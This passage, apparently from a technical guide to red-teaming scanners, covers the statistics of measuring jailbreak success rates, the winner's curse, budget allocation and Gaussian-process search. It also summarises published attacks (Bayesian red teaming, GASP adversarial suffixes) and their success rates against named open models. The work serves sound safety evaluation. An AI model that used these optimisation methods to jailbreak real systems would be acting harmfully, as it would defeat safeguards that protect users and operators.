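$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{k}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{km}$$

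The first term comes from the choice of goals, and only adding more goals will reduce it. The second comes from randomness in the target's responses and shrinks as the total number of generations grows.

Suppose the mean success rate is 0.30 and the variance between goals is 0.06. If p is the success rate for a single goal, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.30 − 0.30² − 0.06 = 0.15. With a budget of 100 generations, testing 100 goals once each gives the estimated mean a variance of 0.0006 + 0.0015 = 0.0021, or a standard error of 0.046. Testing 10 goals ten times each gives a variance of 0.006 + 0.0015 = 0.0075, or a standard error of 0.087. Even an unlimited number of generations on those 10 goals would leave a standard error of 0.077.

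A tester who put all 100 results from the second design into the binomial formula would report a standard error of 0.046, about half the correct figure. The safe procedure is to calculate a rate for each goal and estimate the standard error from the spread of those k rates. Miller measured the size of this mistake on real evaluations of Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into many languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one, and on a reading test with many questions per passage it was three times the naive one. A scan that sends one goal in ten languages and counts ten independent attempts would underestimate the standard error in the same way. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an analysis by Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are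 40% to 60% too small.

Correcting the formula is not enough when there are only a few goals. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that the corrected intervals were still too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own difficulty came close to the intended coverage.

It isn't known how much red-teaming goals vary in general. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in tests of correctness, a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average score, describes the spread of question difficulty well. For an average of 0.30, this distribution would give a between-goal variance of 0.105, and the error with 10 goals tested ten times each would rise to 0.107. But a safeguard that blocks some kinds of request completely and others hardly at all could produce a different spread.

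The first term belongs in the calculation only if the claim extends beyond the goals tested. A search that maximises the average over ten particular goals, and draws conclusions only about those ten, has no error from choosing goals. In the example, with the 100 generations split equally between the goals, its standard error is √0.0015, or 0.039. If the tester instead claims that the setting succeeds 30% of the time on harmful requests of this type, the goals are a sample and the standard error is 0.087.

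### Comparing settings on the same goals

If setting A gets ten easy goals and setting B ten hard ones, A may look better for that reason alone. Testing both on the same goals removes much of this error, because a hard goal tends to lower both rates. The variance of the measured difference becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_A)+\mathrm{Var}(p_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,p_B)}{k}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_A(1-p_A)]+\mathbb{E}[p_B(1-p_B)]}{km}$$

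The covariance term measures how much the goals that are easy under setting A are also easy under setting B. The table gives standard errors for 100 generations per setting, assuming that both settings have the variances from the example above and that their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across goals.

| Goals × generations per goal | One setting's rate | Difference, separate goals | Difference, shared goals |
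|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.057 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.087 | 0.122 | 0.073 |

Testing both settings on the same goals helps most when there are few goals. It cuts the error in the measured difference by 40% with 10 goals, but by only about 12% with 100, because randomness in the responses already causes most of the error with 100 goals. Under the same assumptions, a tester could tell a success rate of 0.30 from one of 0.40 with about 280 shared goals tested once per setting, or with 71 tested five times per setting.

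Testing two settings on the same goals doesn't make the comparison more precise if the settings succeed on different goals. Suppose one framing works mainly on requests for code and another mainly on requests for persuasive text. Their success probabilities across a mixed set of goals would be nearly uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated. With a negative correlation, sharing goals would make the comparison less precise than using separate goals. Settings that differ in a single option are probably more likely to succeed on the same goals, though a tester should check this in the results.

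On HumanEval, which tests whether models solve 164 programming problems correctly, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference between two models at about 11 percentage points when the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. Pairing the results by problem and averaging several answers to each reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two language models by fitting one statistical model with a separate term for each group of questions. A surrogate with a term for each goal would extend it to a search over many settings.

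Testing every setting on the same ten goals improves the ranking of settings but not the accuracy of their success rates. If the goals happen to be easy, every setting's rate is too high by a similar amount.

### What temperature zero and fixed seeds remove

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should return the same response. Each goal then either always succeeds or always fails, so temperature zero mostly turns variation between generations into variation between goals rather than removing the noise.

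If the mean in the example stayed at 0.30, the between-goal variance would rise from 0.06 to 0.21 and the variance between generations would fall to zero. The standard error from testing 10 goals ten times each would then be 0.145 instead of 0.087, because nine of every ten responses would be copies. With 100 goals tested once each, it would stay at 0.046. Wang found a similar pattern on a code-reasoning test, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the questions at 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8.

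Changing the temperature can also change the mean. Miller gives an example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average score is 67% at normal temperature but 75% at temperature zero, where every chance above one half becomes a certainty. In red-teaming, it is more worrying when testing at temperature zero understates the success rate. A prompt that succeeds in 5% of generations will probably show no success at temperature zero, yet an attacker who sends it 50 times at normal temperature has a 92% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate against Llama 2 chat models stayed near 0.2 under most sampling controls, changing only at the highest temperatures, while the success probabilities of individual prompts moved considerably. So a tester should use the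 temperature at which people will use the target.

A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable without changing the probabilities behind them. This helps reproduce a particular failure, but each response is still a single draw, so ten responses from ten fixed seeds have the same sampling error as ten from random seeds. Changing the prompt or updating the target can change the response under the same seed. Wang calls both fixed seeds and low temperature brittle because they remove variation only for exactly the same model.

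Neither control guarantees identical responses from a hosted model. Servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which token ranks highest, after which the responses diverge.

### The winner's curse

Errors that average zero for each setting stop averaging zero once a search picks out the highest result. Suppose 100 settings all have a true rate of 0.20, and each gets 10 independent generations. Let F(j) be the binomial probability that one setting has at most j successes. The best of the 100 has at most j successes only if all of them do, which has probability F(j)¹⁰⁰. The expected number of successes for the best setting is therefore

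$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}]=\sum_{j=0}^{9}\Big(1-F(j)^{100}\Big)\approx 4+0.96+0.47+0.08+0.01\approx 5.5$$

The first four terms are each almost exactly 1, so the best measured rate averages about 0.55, nearly three times the true rate that all the settings share. With 50 generations per setting it would average 0.35, and with 350 it would still be more than 5 percentage points too high.

An ordinary significance test does not protect against this. A particular setting with a true rate of 0.20 has a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least 6 times in 10, so such a result looks like strong evidence of a higher rate. But the chance that at least one of the 100 settings does this is 47%. Corrections for multiple comparisons, which *evalci* applies across every pair it compares, reduce false alarms but leave the winning rate just as inflated.

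*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. "Winner's curse" originally referred to a similar problem in auctions and tenders, where the contractor who bids lowest has probably underestimated the cost. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the bias is never negative. The chosen setting's measured rate is at least as high as that of the truly best setting, and its true rate is no higher. Its overstatement is therefore at least as large as the measurement error on the truly best setting, which averages zero.

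The bias depends on the number of settings and the noise in each. When all the true values are equal, the average overstatement is 0.85 standard errors for three settings and 1.54 for ten (Smith and Winkler, reproduced by Ben-Haim). Real differences between the settings reduce it. For three settings whose true values are one standard error apart, the average is 0.54 standard errors, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of the 0.22 in their original paper. At two standard errors apart, it is 0.21.

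Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior, which pulls extreme results towards the average. If the true rates of the 100 settings follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the prior carries the same weight as 15 earlier generations with 3 successes. A setting that then succeeds in 7 of 10 generations gets an adjusted rate of (3 + 7)/(15 + 10) = 0.40, while one that succeeds in 35 of 50 gets (3 + 35)/(15 + 50) = 0.58. With 10 generations per setting, the best measured rate averages about 0.68, but the true rate of that setting averages about 0.39. A Gaussian-process surrogate makes the same kind of adjustment when it predicts 0.35 for a setting with a measured rate of 0.40.

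The adjustment is only as accurate as the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get one. In a scan of many settings, the analyst can estimate the prior from the measured rates. If every setting had a true rate of 0.20 and was measured on 10 independent generations, binomial noise alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 0.13. An observed spread no wider than this suggests that the settings hardly differ and that the highest measured rate is mostly luck.

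The bias is large in practice when a program searches over prompts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of items. With 16 items in that set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 items the loop had never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Two existing prompt optimisers also overstated their gains with 16 items, GEPA by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7. None of these tasks involved attacks, but a red-teaming search over prompt options also chooses the best of many noisy scores on a small, reused set.

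Picking the highest scorer can still be sensible. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a 2007 paper on the same bias, stresses that the mistake is believing the score. Hu and Tang found that stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces the bias to using the same data to choose a prompt and to report its performance, so the remedy is to measure performance on new data. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used in the selection, the average bias disappeared, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

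In red-teaming, the new data can be fresh generations on the same goals or results on goals that the search never used. Fresh generations remove the effect of luck in the sampled responses, but a setting may still have scored best because it happened to suit those ten goals. A claim about goals in general therefore needs new goals as well.

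## How to divide a fixed number of generations among settings

The more generations a scanner uses on each setting, the fewer settings it can try. A tester with 2,000 generations and 120 settings could give each setting 16 of them, but a measured rate of 0.40 would then have a standard error of 0.12, too large to rank the better settings. The tester could instead give a few settings several hundred generations each, which would measure them well but might leave out the best setting.

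### Trying a new setting or repeating an old one

In the earlier Gaussian-process example, the scanner ran 50 generations on one setting, and each changed option multiplied the correlation between settings by 0.7. Suppose it can run another 50, either on that setting or on a neighbour that differs in one option. The table gives the surrogate's standard deviation for each setting afterwards.

| Use of the next 50 generations | Tested setting | Neighbour |
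|---|---|---|
| Not yet spent | 0.063 | 0.116 |
| Repeat the tested setting | 0.047 | 0.112 |
| Test the neighbour | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Testing a neighbouring setting removes more total uncertainty than retesting the first one, so new settings are usually the better choice early in a search. However, testing a neighbour does little to show whether the first setting's high rate was luck, so replicates become more valuable once a few settings lead and the tester has to choose between them.

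Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, worked out when to replicate, meaning repeat a run at a location already tried, while fitting a Gaussian process to noisy simulations. They prove that the next run should be a replicate if the noise at every possible new location exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much a run there would improve the model's predictions. Their program also plans several runs ahead, comparing whether to try a new location before or after replicating, and takes the first step of the better plan. In a one-dimensional example with 500 runs, one of the two most accurate versions used 60 distinct locations and repeated some of them as many as 30 times.

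To adjust how far ahead the program looks, they use a formula from earlier work for dividing runs among locations already chosen:

$$a_i\propto\sqrt{r_i\,K_i}$$

Here a_i is the number of generations at setting i, r_i is the noise variance of one generation's result there, and K_i measures how strongly that result affects predictions elsewhere. For a pass-or-fail result with true rate p, r_i is p(1 − p), so a setting with a true rate of 0.40 would get about 3.5 times as many generations as one with a rate of 0.02 and the same K_i.

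This method aims for accurate predictions for every setting. That suits a tester who wants to map where a target tends to fail, but a tester looking only for the highest rate doesn't need accurate figures for settings with low rates.

### Why expected improvement follows lucky results

The standard formula for expected improvement treats the best measured rate as exact. Suppose setting L has a true rate of 0.30 but, by luck, succeeds in 6 of its first 10 generations.

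The surrogate then raises its predictions for L's neighbours, while the formula compares every candidate with 0.60. With the same prior and kernel as before, a neighbour that differs from L in one option has about four times the expected improvement of a setting that differs in all four options. A lucky result therefore leads the scanner to explore around L. If it scores only untested settings, as a noise-free search would, it never retests L.

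A common fix is to replace the best measured rate with the surrogate's highest predicted rate. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, found that this approach can still cluster trials and explore too little when noise is high. One reason is that it ignores the correlation between a candidate and the current best setting.

For example, suppose the leader has a predicted rate of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and candidates P and Q each have a predicted rate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the formula treats the leader's rate as fixed at 0.35, both candidates have an expected improvement of 0.027. But suppose P has a correlation of 0.8 with the leader and Q has none. P will then usually be high only when the leader is high too. When the formula accounts for the leader's uncertainty and these correlations, the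 expected improvement over the leader is 0.013 for P and 0.032 for Q.

The noisy expected improvement of Letham and colleagues makes this allowance for all the tested settings at once:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{NEI}}(x)=\int \mathrm{EI}\big(x\mid \mathbf{f}\big)\,p(\mathbf{f}\mid \text{results})\,d\mathbf{f}$$

The vector **f** holds the unknown true rates of the tested settings. The program draws a plausible set of these rates from the surrogate, calculates ordinary expected improvement as if they were exact, and averages the results over many draws. In simulations on four artificial problems, each with 50 noisy evaluations and 100 repeats, Letham and colleagues found that this method did at least as well as three alternatives on every problem, and usually better.

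Those problems had continuous inputs, and the method has a flaw that matters more on a grid of prompt options. It assigns no value to testing the same setting again, because a setting can't improve on itself. In a continuous space, the search can check a promising point by testing others very close to it. But a prompt's nearest neighbour differs by a whole option, and in the table above, testing that neighbour barely reduced the uncertainty about the first setting. Letham and colleagues say this flaw keeps the method from being useful for discrete problems.

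The knowledge gradient scores a trial by the expected rise in the highest predicted rate, so it can give value to more generations on a setting already tested. Suppose the leader has a predicted rate of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the runner-up has 0.33, and an untested setting has 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the settings are independent, ten more generations on the leader score about 0.007, and ten on the untested setting score about 0.001. The leader scores higher because a poor result there would make the tester switch to the runner-up, while only an exceptional result on the untested setting would change the tester's choice.

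One more generation on the leading setting is worth only 0.0004, because a single result rarely changes which setting is chosen. A scanner that uses the knowledge gradient should therefore calculate the value of a batch of generations, or it may stop replicating too early.

### Successive halving

A simpler approach treats each setting as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Best-arm identification with a fixed budget uses a set number of pulls to find the machine with the highest rate. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, distinguish this from regret minimisation, which tries to collect as many successes as possible along the way. Regret-minimising algorithms, including the standard upper-confidence-bound method, keep pulling the machine that looks best so far, so they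 are inefficient at checking whether another is better. The same distinction applies to bandit algorithms that choose between jailbreak prompts.

Successive halving is a standard method for best-arm identification. For K settings and a budget of N generations, it works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂K rounds, rounded up.
2. Split the first round's share equally among all the settings.
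3. Rank the settings by success rate and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat with the survivors until one remains.

With 120 settings, the 2,000 generations are divided into seven rounds of about 285 each. If the scanner keeps earlier results, the allocation is as follows.

| Round | Settings | New generations each | Total each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 15 |
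| 4 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| 5 | 8 | 35 | 69 |
| 6 | 4 | 71 | 140 |
| 7 | 2 | 142 | 282 |

The last two settings get about 280 generations each, compared with 16 under uniform testing. This lowers the standard error at a rate of 0.40 from 0.12 to 0.03. Each setting's total is also close to the roughly 350 generations needed to distinguish reliably between rates of 0.30 and 0.40.

But the first round drops half the settings after two generations each. Suppose the best setting has a true rate of 0.40 and the other 119 have 0.10. The best setting has a 36% chance of failing both times. About 23 of the others will have at least one success, which leaves about 37 places in the next round for the roughly 97 settings with none. If the scanner fills those places at random, the best setting drops out in the first round 22% of the time.

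Later rounds eliminate the best setting in about another 5% of runs, so halving finds it about 73% of the time. Giving every setting 16 generations would rank it first about 68% of the time. The main benefit of halving in this example is therefore a far more accurate estimate of the winner's rate.

A tester can do better by using more generations in the first round. Giving each setting five generations takes 600 instead of 240, but it cuts the chance of dropping the best setting in that round to about 7%. The remaining 1,400 generations still allow about 140 for each of the last four settings, and the chance of finding the best setting rises to about 90%.

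No such adjustment helps much against a well-defended target. If the best setting succeeds 5% of the time and the others never do, two generations per setting will usually all fail. The first round then chooses at random which settings to keep, and the best one is dropped 45% of the time.

These calculations also assume that each generation uses a goal drawn at random. If the first round tests every setting on the same two goals, and the target refuses both under every setting, the round provides no evidence about which settings are better.

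### Prompt selection on ordinary tasks

Researchers who choose prompts for ordinary tasks, such as answering questions or solving maths problems, face the same shortage of trials. The three studies below scored prompts on how well the model did such tasks, usually by comparing its answers with known correct ones, and none of them involved jailbreaks.

Shi and colleagues built a family of methods called TRIPLE, which includes successive halving. Their main tests used 12 tasks and repeated each run 20 times. With 30 candidate prompts and 150 model calls, or five calls per prompt on average, successive halving chose prompts with about 15% higher accuracy than those chosen by uniform testing, on both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It beat the upper-confidence-bound method by 5% to 6%.

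On GPT-3.5, the two TRIPLE methods that share information between prompts were about 8% better than uniform testing at 20 calls per prompt, but at 30 calls all the methods did about equally well. An adaptive method therefore helps most when the tester can run only a few generations per setting.

When choosing the 12 tasks, Shi and colleagues excluded those on which every candidate prompt scored near zero or near one. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a well-defended target is much like the excluded tasks, so the gains they report may not carry over to it.

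*Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2024) addresses the risk of losing a good prompt in the first round by using Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times, each time starting with a different number of items per prompt. With 80 test items, a minimum of 10 items per prompt and halving at each stage, Hyperband would start one run with 8 prompts on 10 items, another with 6 on 20, a third with 4 on 40, and a fourth with 4 on all 80. The runs that start with few items cover more prompts, while those that start with more items are less likely to drop a good prompt by chance.

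Hyperband normally picks its starting prompts at random, but HbBoPs, a version by Schneider and colleagues, picks them by expected improvement from a Gaussian process. It fits the Gaussian process only to scores from the largest number of items for which it has at least four results, which keeps noisier early scores from distorting its predictions. It chooses the final prompt only from those tested on every item.

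The experiments tested the methods on ten tasks and three models, using 250 prompts made by combining five instructions with 50 sets of examples. Each method could make only as many model calls as it takes to test 25 prompts in full. The table gives the average error on new test items, scaled so that the best of the 250 prompts scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Random search | 0.214 |
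| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 0.211 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.198 |
| Successive halving (TRIPLE) | 0.159 |
| HbBoPs | 0.150 |

The methods that varied how many items they tested each prompt on did clearly better than those that tested every prompt on all of them. Standard Bayesian optimisation barely beat random search, partly because its surrogate worked poorly with the 768 numbers that encoded each prompt's text. The surrogate in HbBoPs has a learned step that compresses these numbers first.

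Most of HbBoPs's advantage over halving came early in the search. After a quarter of the budget, its average error was 24% lower, but by the end the typical difference on new items was close to zero for all three models. The surrogate still helped on the items used for selection, where choosing prompts with it instead of at random reduced Hyperband's final error by 31%.

MIPRO, introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), divides its calls between small-batch tests and full tests. It uses the multivariate tree-structured Parzen estimator to choose combinations of instructions and examples, and scores each choice on a small random batch of training items. At regular intervals, it tests the combinations with the best average scores so far on the full training set. It returns the fully tested combination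 that scored best.

A scanner could easily copy this plan by using tests on small batches to guide the search and running a full test on a setting before selecting it as the best. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report that MIPRO beat other optimisers on five of seven tasks, but that result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the batches contributed. Schneider and colleagues' comparison doesn't show this either, because they ran MIPROv2 with a full test for every prompt.

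### Getting more from each generation

Pooling results across settings that share an option makes the first round of halving less dependent on chance. If 120 settings get two generations each, a framing that appears in 24 of them has 48 generations in total. At a success rate of 0.20, the standard error of the framing's average is about 0.06, compared with 0.28 for a single setting. A scanner can fit a surrogate to all 240 results and drop the settings with the lowest predicted success rates. A good setting that fails twice by chance may then survive because similar settings did well.

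Two of the TRIPLE methods work along these lines. One groups prompts with similar text, finds the best group, and then searches only within it. The other trains a model to predict each prompt's score and uses the predictions to decide which prompts to drop. Both can start when there are more prompts than calls. With 150 prompts and 100 calls, they beat Bayesian optimisation with standard expected improvement by 21% and 28% on GPT-3.5. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether noise in the best score caused the difference.

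Pooling can discard a setting that succeeds only because of an unusual combination of options. To reduce this risk, a scanner could keep any setting that has either good results of its own or a good prediction from the surrogate.

Stopping rules save generations by dropping unpromising settings early. If the tester cares only about success rates of 0.30 or more, the scanner can drop a setting after nine failed attacks in a row, because a setting with a rate of 0.30 would produce that run less than 5% of the time. If a rate of 0.02 also matters, the same confidence requires 149 failed attacks in a row. Applying that rule to all 120 settings could take nearly 18,000 generations, so early stopping saves little when successful attacks are rare.

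Scanners usually send many requests in parallel. Halving allows this because all the tests in a round can run together. In Bayesian optimisation, however, the five settings with the highest expected improvement tend to be nearly identical if chosen together for a batch.

Letham and colleagues instead choose the first setting as usual, then choose the second by averaging over the results that the first might give, and so on. In an experiment on a Facebook ranking system, they tested 31 configurations in a first batch and only three in a second. One of those three beat everything in the first batch while meeting the experiment's quality constraint. Thompson sampling is simpler to run in parallel because each setting in the batch can come from a separate random draw. Branke and colleagues mention recent work suggesting that choosing batches may be easier than researchers first assumed.

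A graded score from the judge can also reduce the number of generations needed. A pass-or-fail result with a mean of 0.30 has a variance of 0.21. If a graded score between 0 and 1 has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, its variance is about 0.06, so it gives the same precision with less than a third as many generations.

The setting with the highest average score may not have the highest success rate. With a success threshold of 0.5, a setting that always scores 0.4 never succeeds, yet its average is higher than that of a setting that scores 1 on 30% of generations and 0 on the rest. It is safer to use graded scores to choose which settings to test, and pass-or-fail results to choose the winner.

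### Retesting the finalists

At the end, the tester has to name a winner without knowing any setting's true rate. Branke and colleagues say that estimating the current best solution is a continuing difficulty in judging searches on noisy problems. Letham and colleagues describe two common rules, choosing the setting with the highest predicted rate or the one with the best quantile. For example, one setting might have a predicted rate of 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and another 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The first has the higher prediction, but the second is the safer choice because its 10th percentile is 0.36, compared with 0.29 for the first.

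Either way, the tester shouldn't report the winner's success rate from the search, because the winner's curse inflates it. In the HbBoPs experiments, for example, the average scaled error was 0.029 on the items used to choose prompts, so the method had found nearly the best prompt for those items. On new items, the error was 0.150.

The remedy is to reserve part of the budget, before the search begins, for a retest. In the halving example, the tester could stop after round five, when four settings remain with 69 generations each. The first five rounds use 1,315 generations, which leaves 685 for the retest, or 171 for each finalist. The retest should use 171 goals that the search never used, with one generation per goal for each finalist. At a true rate of 0.30, each finalist's measured rate would have a standard error of 0.035.

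Retesting four finalists and reporting only the best brings back some of the bias. If all four had a true rate of 0.30, the highest retest result would average about 0.34. The tester can either report all four results or choose one setting before retesting and use all 685 generations on it.

The search and the retest should also use the same definition of success. An attacker who can resend a prompt many times may prefer a setting that works occasionally on every goal to one that works reliably on a few. Successive halving by average success rate could drop the setting that such an attacker prefers in the first round.

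## Experiments that use Gaussian-process search

Two published methods use a Gaussian process to find prompts that make a language model fail. Lee et al. (2023) used one to pick messages from large collections. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) used one to pick among prompts that another language model had written. Neither method searches a grid of prompt-construction options, so both are only indirect evidence for the kind of search proposed in garak.

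### Bayesian red teaming

Researchers had already used Bayesian optimisation to fool classifiers of images, graphs and text. Lee and colleagues adapted it to models that generate text or images, as Bayesian red teaming. The method starts from a pool of between 63,000 and 1 million user inputs, which are whole messages from dialogue datasets or from a language model. Most of the targets were chatbots, and a failure meant an offensive reply, so there was no list of goals for the target to refuse.

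The search works like this:

1. Send 50 random messages from the pool to the target. A judge scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a failure.
2. Turn each message into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts the judge's score from the embedding.
3. Rate the untested messages by expected improvement, with a penalty for wording that repeats the failures already found.
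4. Send a batch of ten messages that rate well and differ from one another, add the results, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With the penalty, the objective for a message u is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}(u)=R(u)-\lambda\,B(u)$$

where R(u) is the judge's score. B(u) is the Self-BLEU score of u together with the failures found so far, which rises as their wording overlaps more. The program raises λ by 1% whenever the failures become more repetitive than a set limit, and lowers it again when they are well within the limit.

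Expected improvement compares each candidate with the best result so far. Lee and colleagues wanted to find many different failures, so they cap the judge's score at 0 when they calculate that best result. A message with a predicted score of 0.2 then still counts as an improvement after another message has scored 0.9. Without the cap, the search would favour increasingly offensive replies.

The selecting version of the method sends messages from the pool unchanged. The editing version can replace up to three words in a message before sending it, and uses two Gaussian processes. One predicts the highest score a message could reach after editing, and the other predicts the score of a particular edit.

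Each message was sent to the target only once. The open chatbots always chose the most probable next token, so their scores had no sampling noise, and these experiments provide little evidence of how well the search would work with noisy scores. They also didn't measure a success rate for any single message. The rates below are the share of all messages sent that produced a failure.

### What the surrogate contributed

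The main experiments tested BlenderBot-3B, a three-billion-parameter chatbot, with a limit of 20,000 messages per run. Lee and colleagues compared their method with several baselines. One picks messages at random, and another sends the messages that a classifier rates as most offensive in themselves. A third trains a language model on the messages in the pool that made the target fail, then has it write new ones. Training that model requires the target's replies to the entire pool, which can take up to a million queries on top of the 20,000.

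The table gives the percentage of messages that produced a failure. The first two pools came from language models and the other three from dialogue datasets.

| Pool | Random | Most offensive first | Surrogate selects | Surrogate selects, with offensiveness scores | Trained generator | Surrogate selects and edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 39.1 |
| OPT-66B | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 70.8 |
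| ConvAI2 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 16.4 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |

Surrogate selection produced twice the failure rate of random picking on the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool and 13 times the rate on the Bloom pool. In each comparison, both methods used the same pool and the same number of queries, so the difference is due to the surrogate.

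However, sending the most offensive messages first did better than the surrogate on three of the five pools, and found almost four times as many failures on the OPT-66B pool. Once the surrogate could also use the offensiveness scores, it matched or beat this ranking on every pool, but by at most 11 percentage points. A simple rule based on what testers already know can therefore account for much of what a surrogate seems to learn. For a scanner, the equivalent rule would be to start with the options that worked best on earlier targets.

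The size of the pool also limited how many failures selection could find. At the random failure rate of 1.1%, the 116,000 messages in the ConvAI2 pool would contain about 1,300 failures, so even a perfect selector would reach a failure rate of only about 6% with 20,000 queries. The surrogate found about 860 failures and the offensiveness ranking about 960, so neither had much room to do better.

The editing version avoids this limit because it creates new messages. On the Bloom pool it found about 7,800 failures, more than three times as many as the trained generator, the best baseline. Its failures were also less repetitive. But it can send many more possible messages than the selecting version, and it also uses a surrogate to choose its edits. Lee and colleagues did not test random edits, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing edits well.

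The gain may also come from the judge, which read the user's message together with the reply in the chatbot experiments. An edit that made the message offensive could therefore raise the score even if the reply was harmless. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with only messages that the classifier rated as safe. The success rate of the editing version, which was helped by the classifier's scores, fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on the Bloom pool and from 45.0% to 21.2% on ConvAI2. That was still nearly three times the best baseline's rate under the same restriction.

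They also had people check 500 exchanges per method from the ConvAI2 experiment, with three raters voting on each.

| Method | Failures according to the judge | Failures according to the raters | Failures according to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot generator | 55 | 48 | 21 |
| Trained generator | 89 | 48 | 25 |
| Surrogate selects and edits | 224 | 186 | 131 |

The raters rejected 93 of the 224 failures that the judge had credited to the editing version, or about 42%. They also found 55 that the judge had missed. After these corrections, the editing version still led the baselines by nearly four to one, but the judge's 45% failure rate was about 8 points too high.

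The clearest evidence that the surrogate helps comes from a test on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that continues a given text. The search looked up continuations in an existing dataset instead of querying the model, and the judge scored only the continuations. Trying the most toxic openings first produced toxic continuations 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random selection. The surrogate reached 50.6%, or 59.1% when it could also use the openings' toxicity scores. So similarity of meaning provided information that ranking by toxicity lacked.

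The results on two chatbots built on GPT-3.5 were less favourable. With 5,000 messages each, the most-offensive-first rule beat surrogate selection by 85.4% to 76.3% on a chatbot with a sarcastic persona and roughly tied with it on the other. The rule also beat the editing version on the sarcastic chatbot, but the editing version won on the other by 64.2% to 40.8%.

The judge's graded score probably helped the search get started. In the Bloom pool, 0.8% of random messages produced a failure, so an opening round of 50 messages would contain no failures about two thirds of the time. Even then, the graded scores showed which messages had come closest to producing one.

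### GASP

Basani and Zhang's method, Generative Adversarial Suffix Prompter (GASP), is closer to what red-teamers usually mean by a jailbreak. It takes requests that the target is supposed to refuse and adds text to the end of each one. A trained language model, the generator, writes this text. The Gaussian process helps find which of the generator's proposals work, and the results are then used to train the generator further.

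For each goal, the generator proposes 20 to 25 candidates. The program uses the generator's internal representation of each candidate as a point in a continuous space. It tests two randomly chosen candidates, fits a Gaussian process to the judge's scores, and uses an acquisition function to choose about four more to test. Further training then makes the generator favour the candidates that scored best. Although the space is continuous, the search can only return candidates that the generator has already written.

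The judge, GASPEval, is a language model that scores each response from 0 to 2 on each of 21 questions. Basani and Zhang also scored the final results with two other judges: StrongREJECT, which uses a separate language model, and a keyword rule that looks for refusals. They tested five open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 100 goals, and compared GASP with six earlier attacks. The table gives attack success rates according to GASPEval, in per cent. An attempt is one finished prompt, which can take several queries to build.

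| Target | GASP, one attempt | GASP, ten attempts | AdvPrompter, one attempt | AdvPrompter, ten attempts | Best of the other five, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64 | 82 | 55 | 77 | 69 |
| Falcon 7B | 86 | 100 | 52 | 93 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 68 | 4 | 17 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 | 64 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

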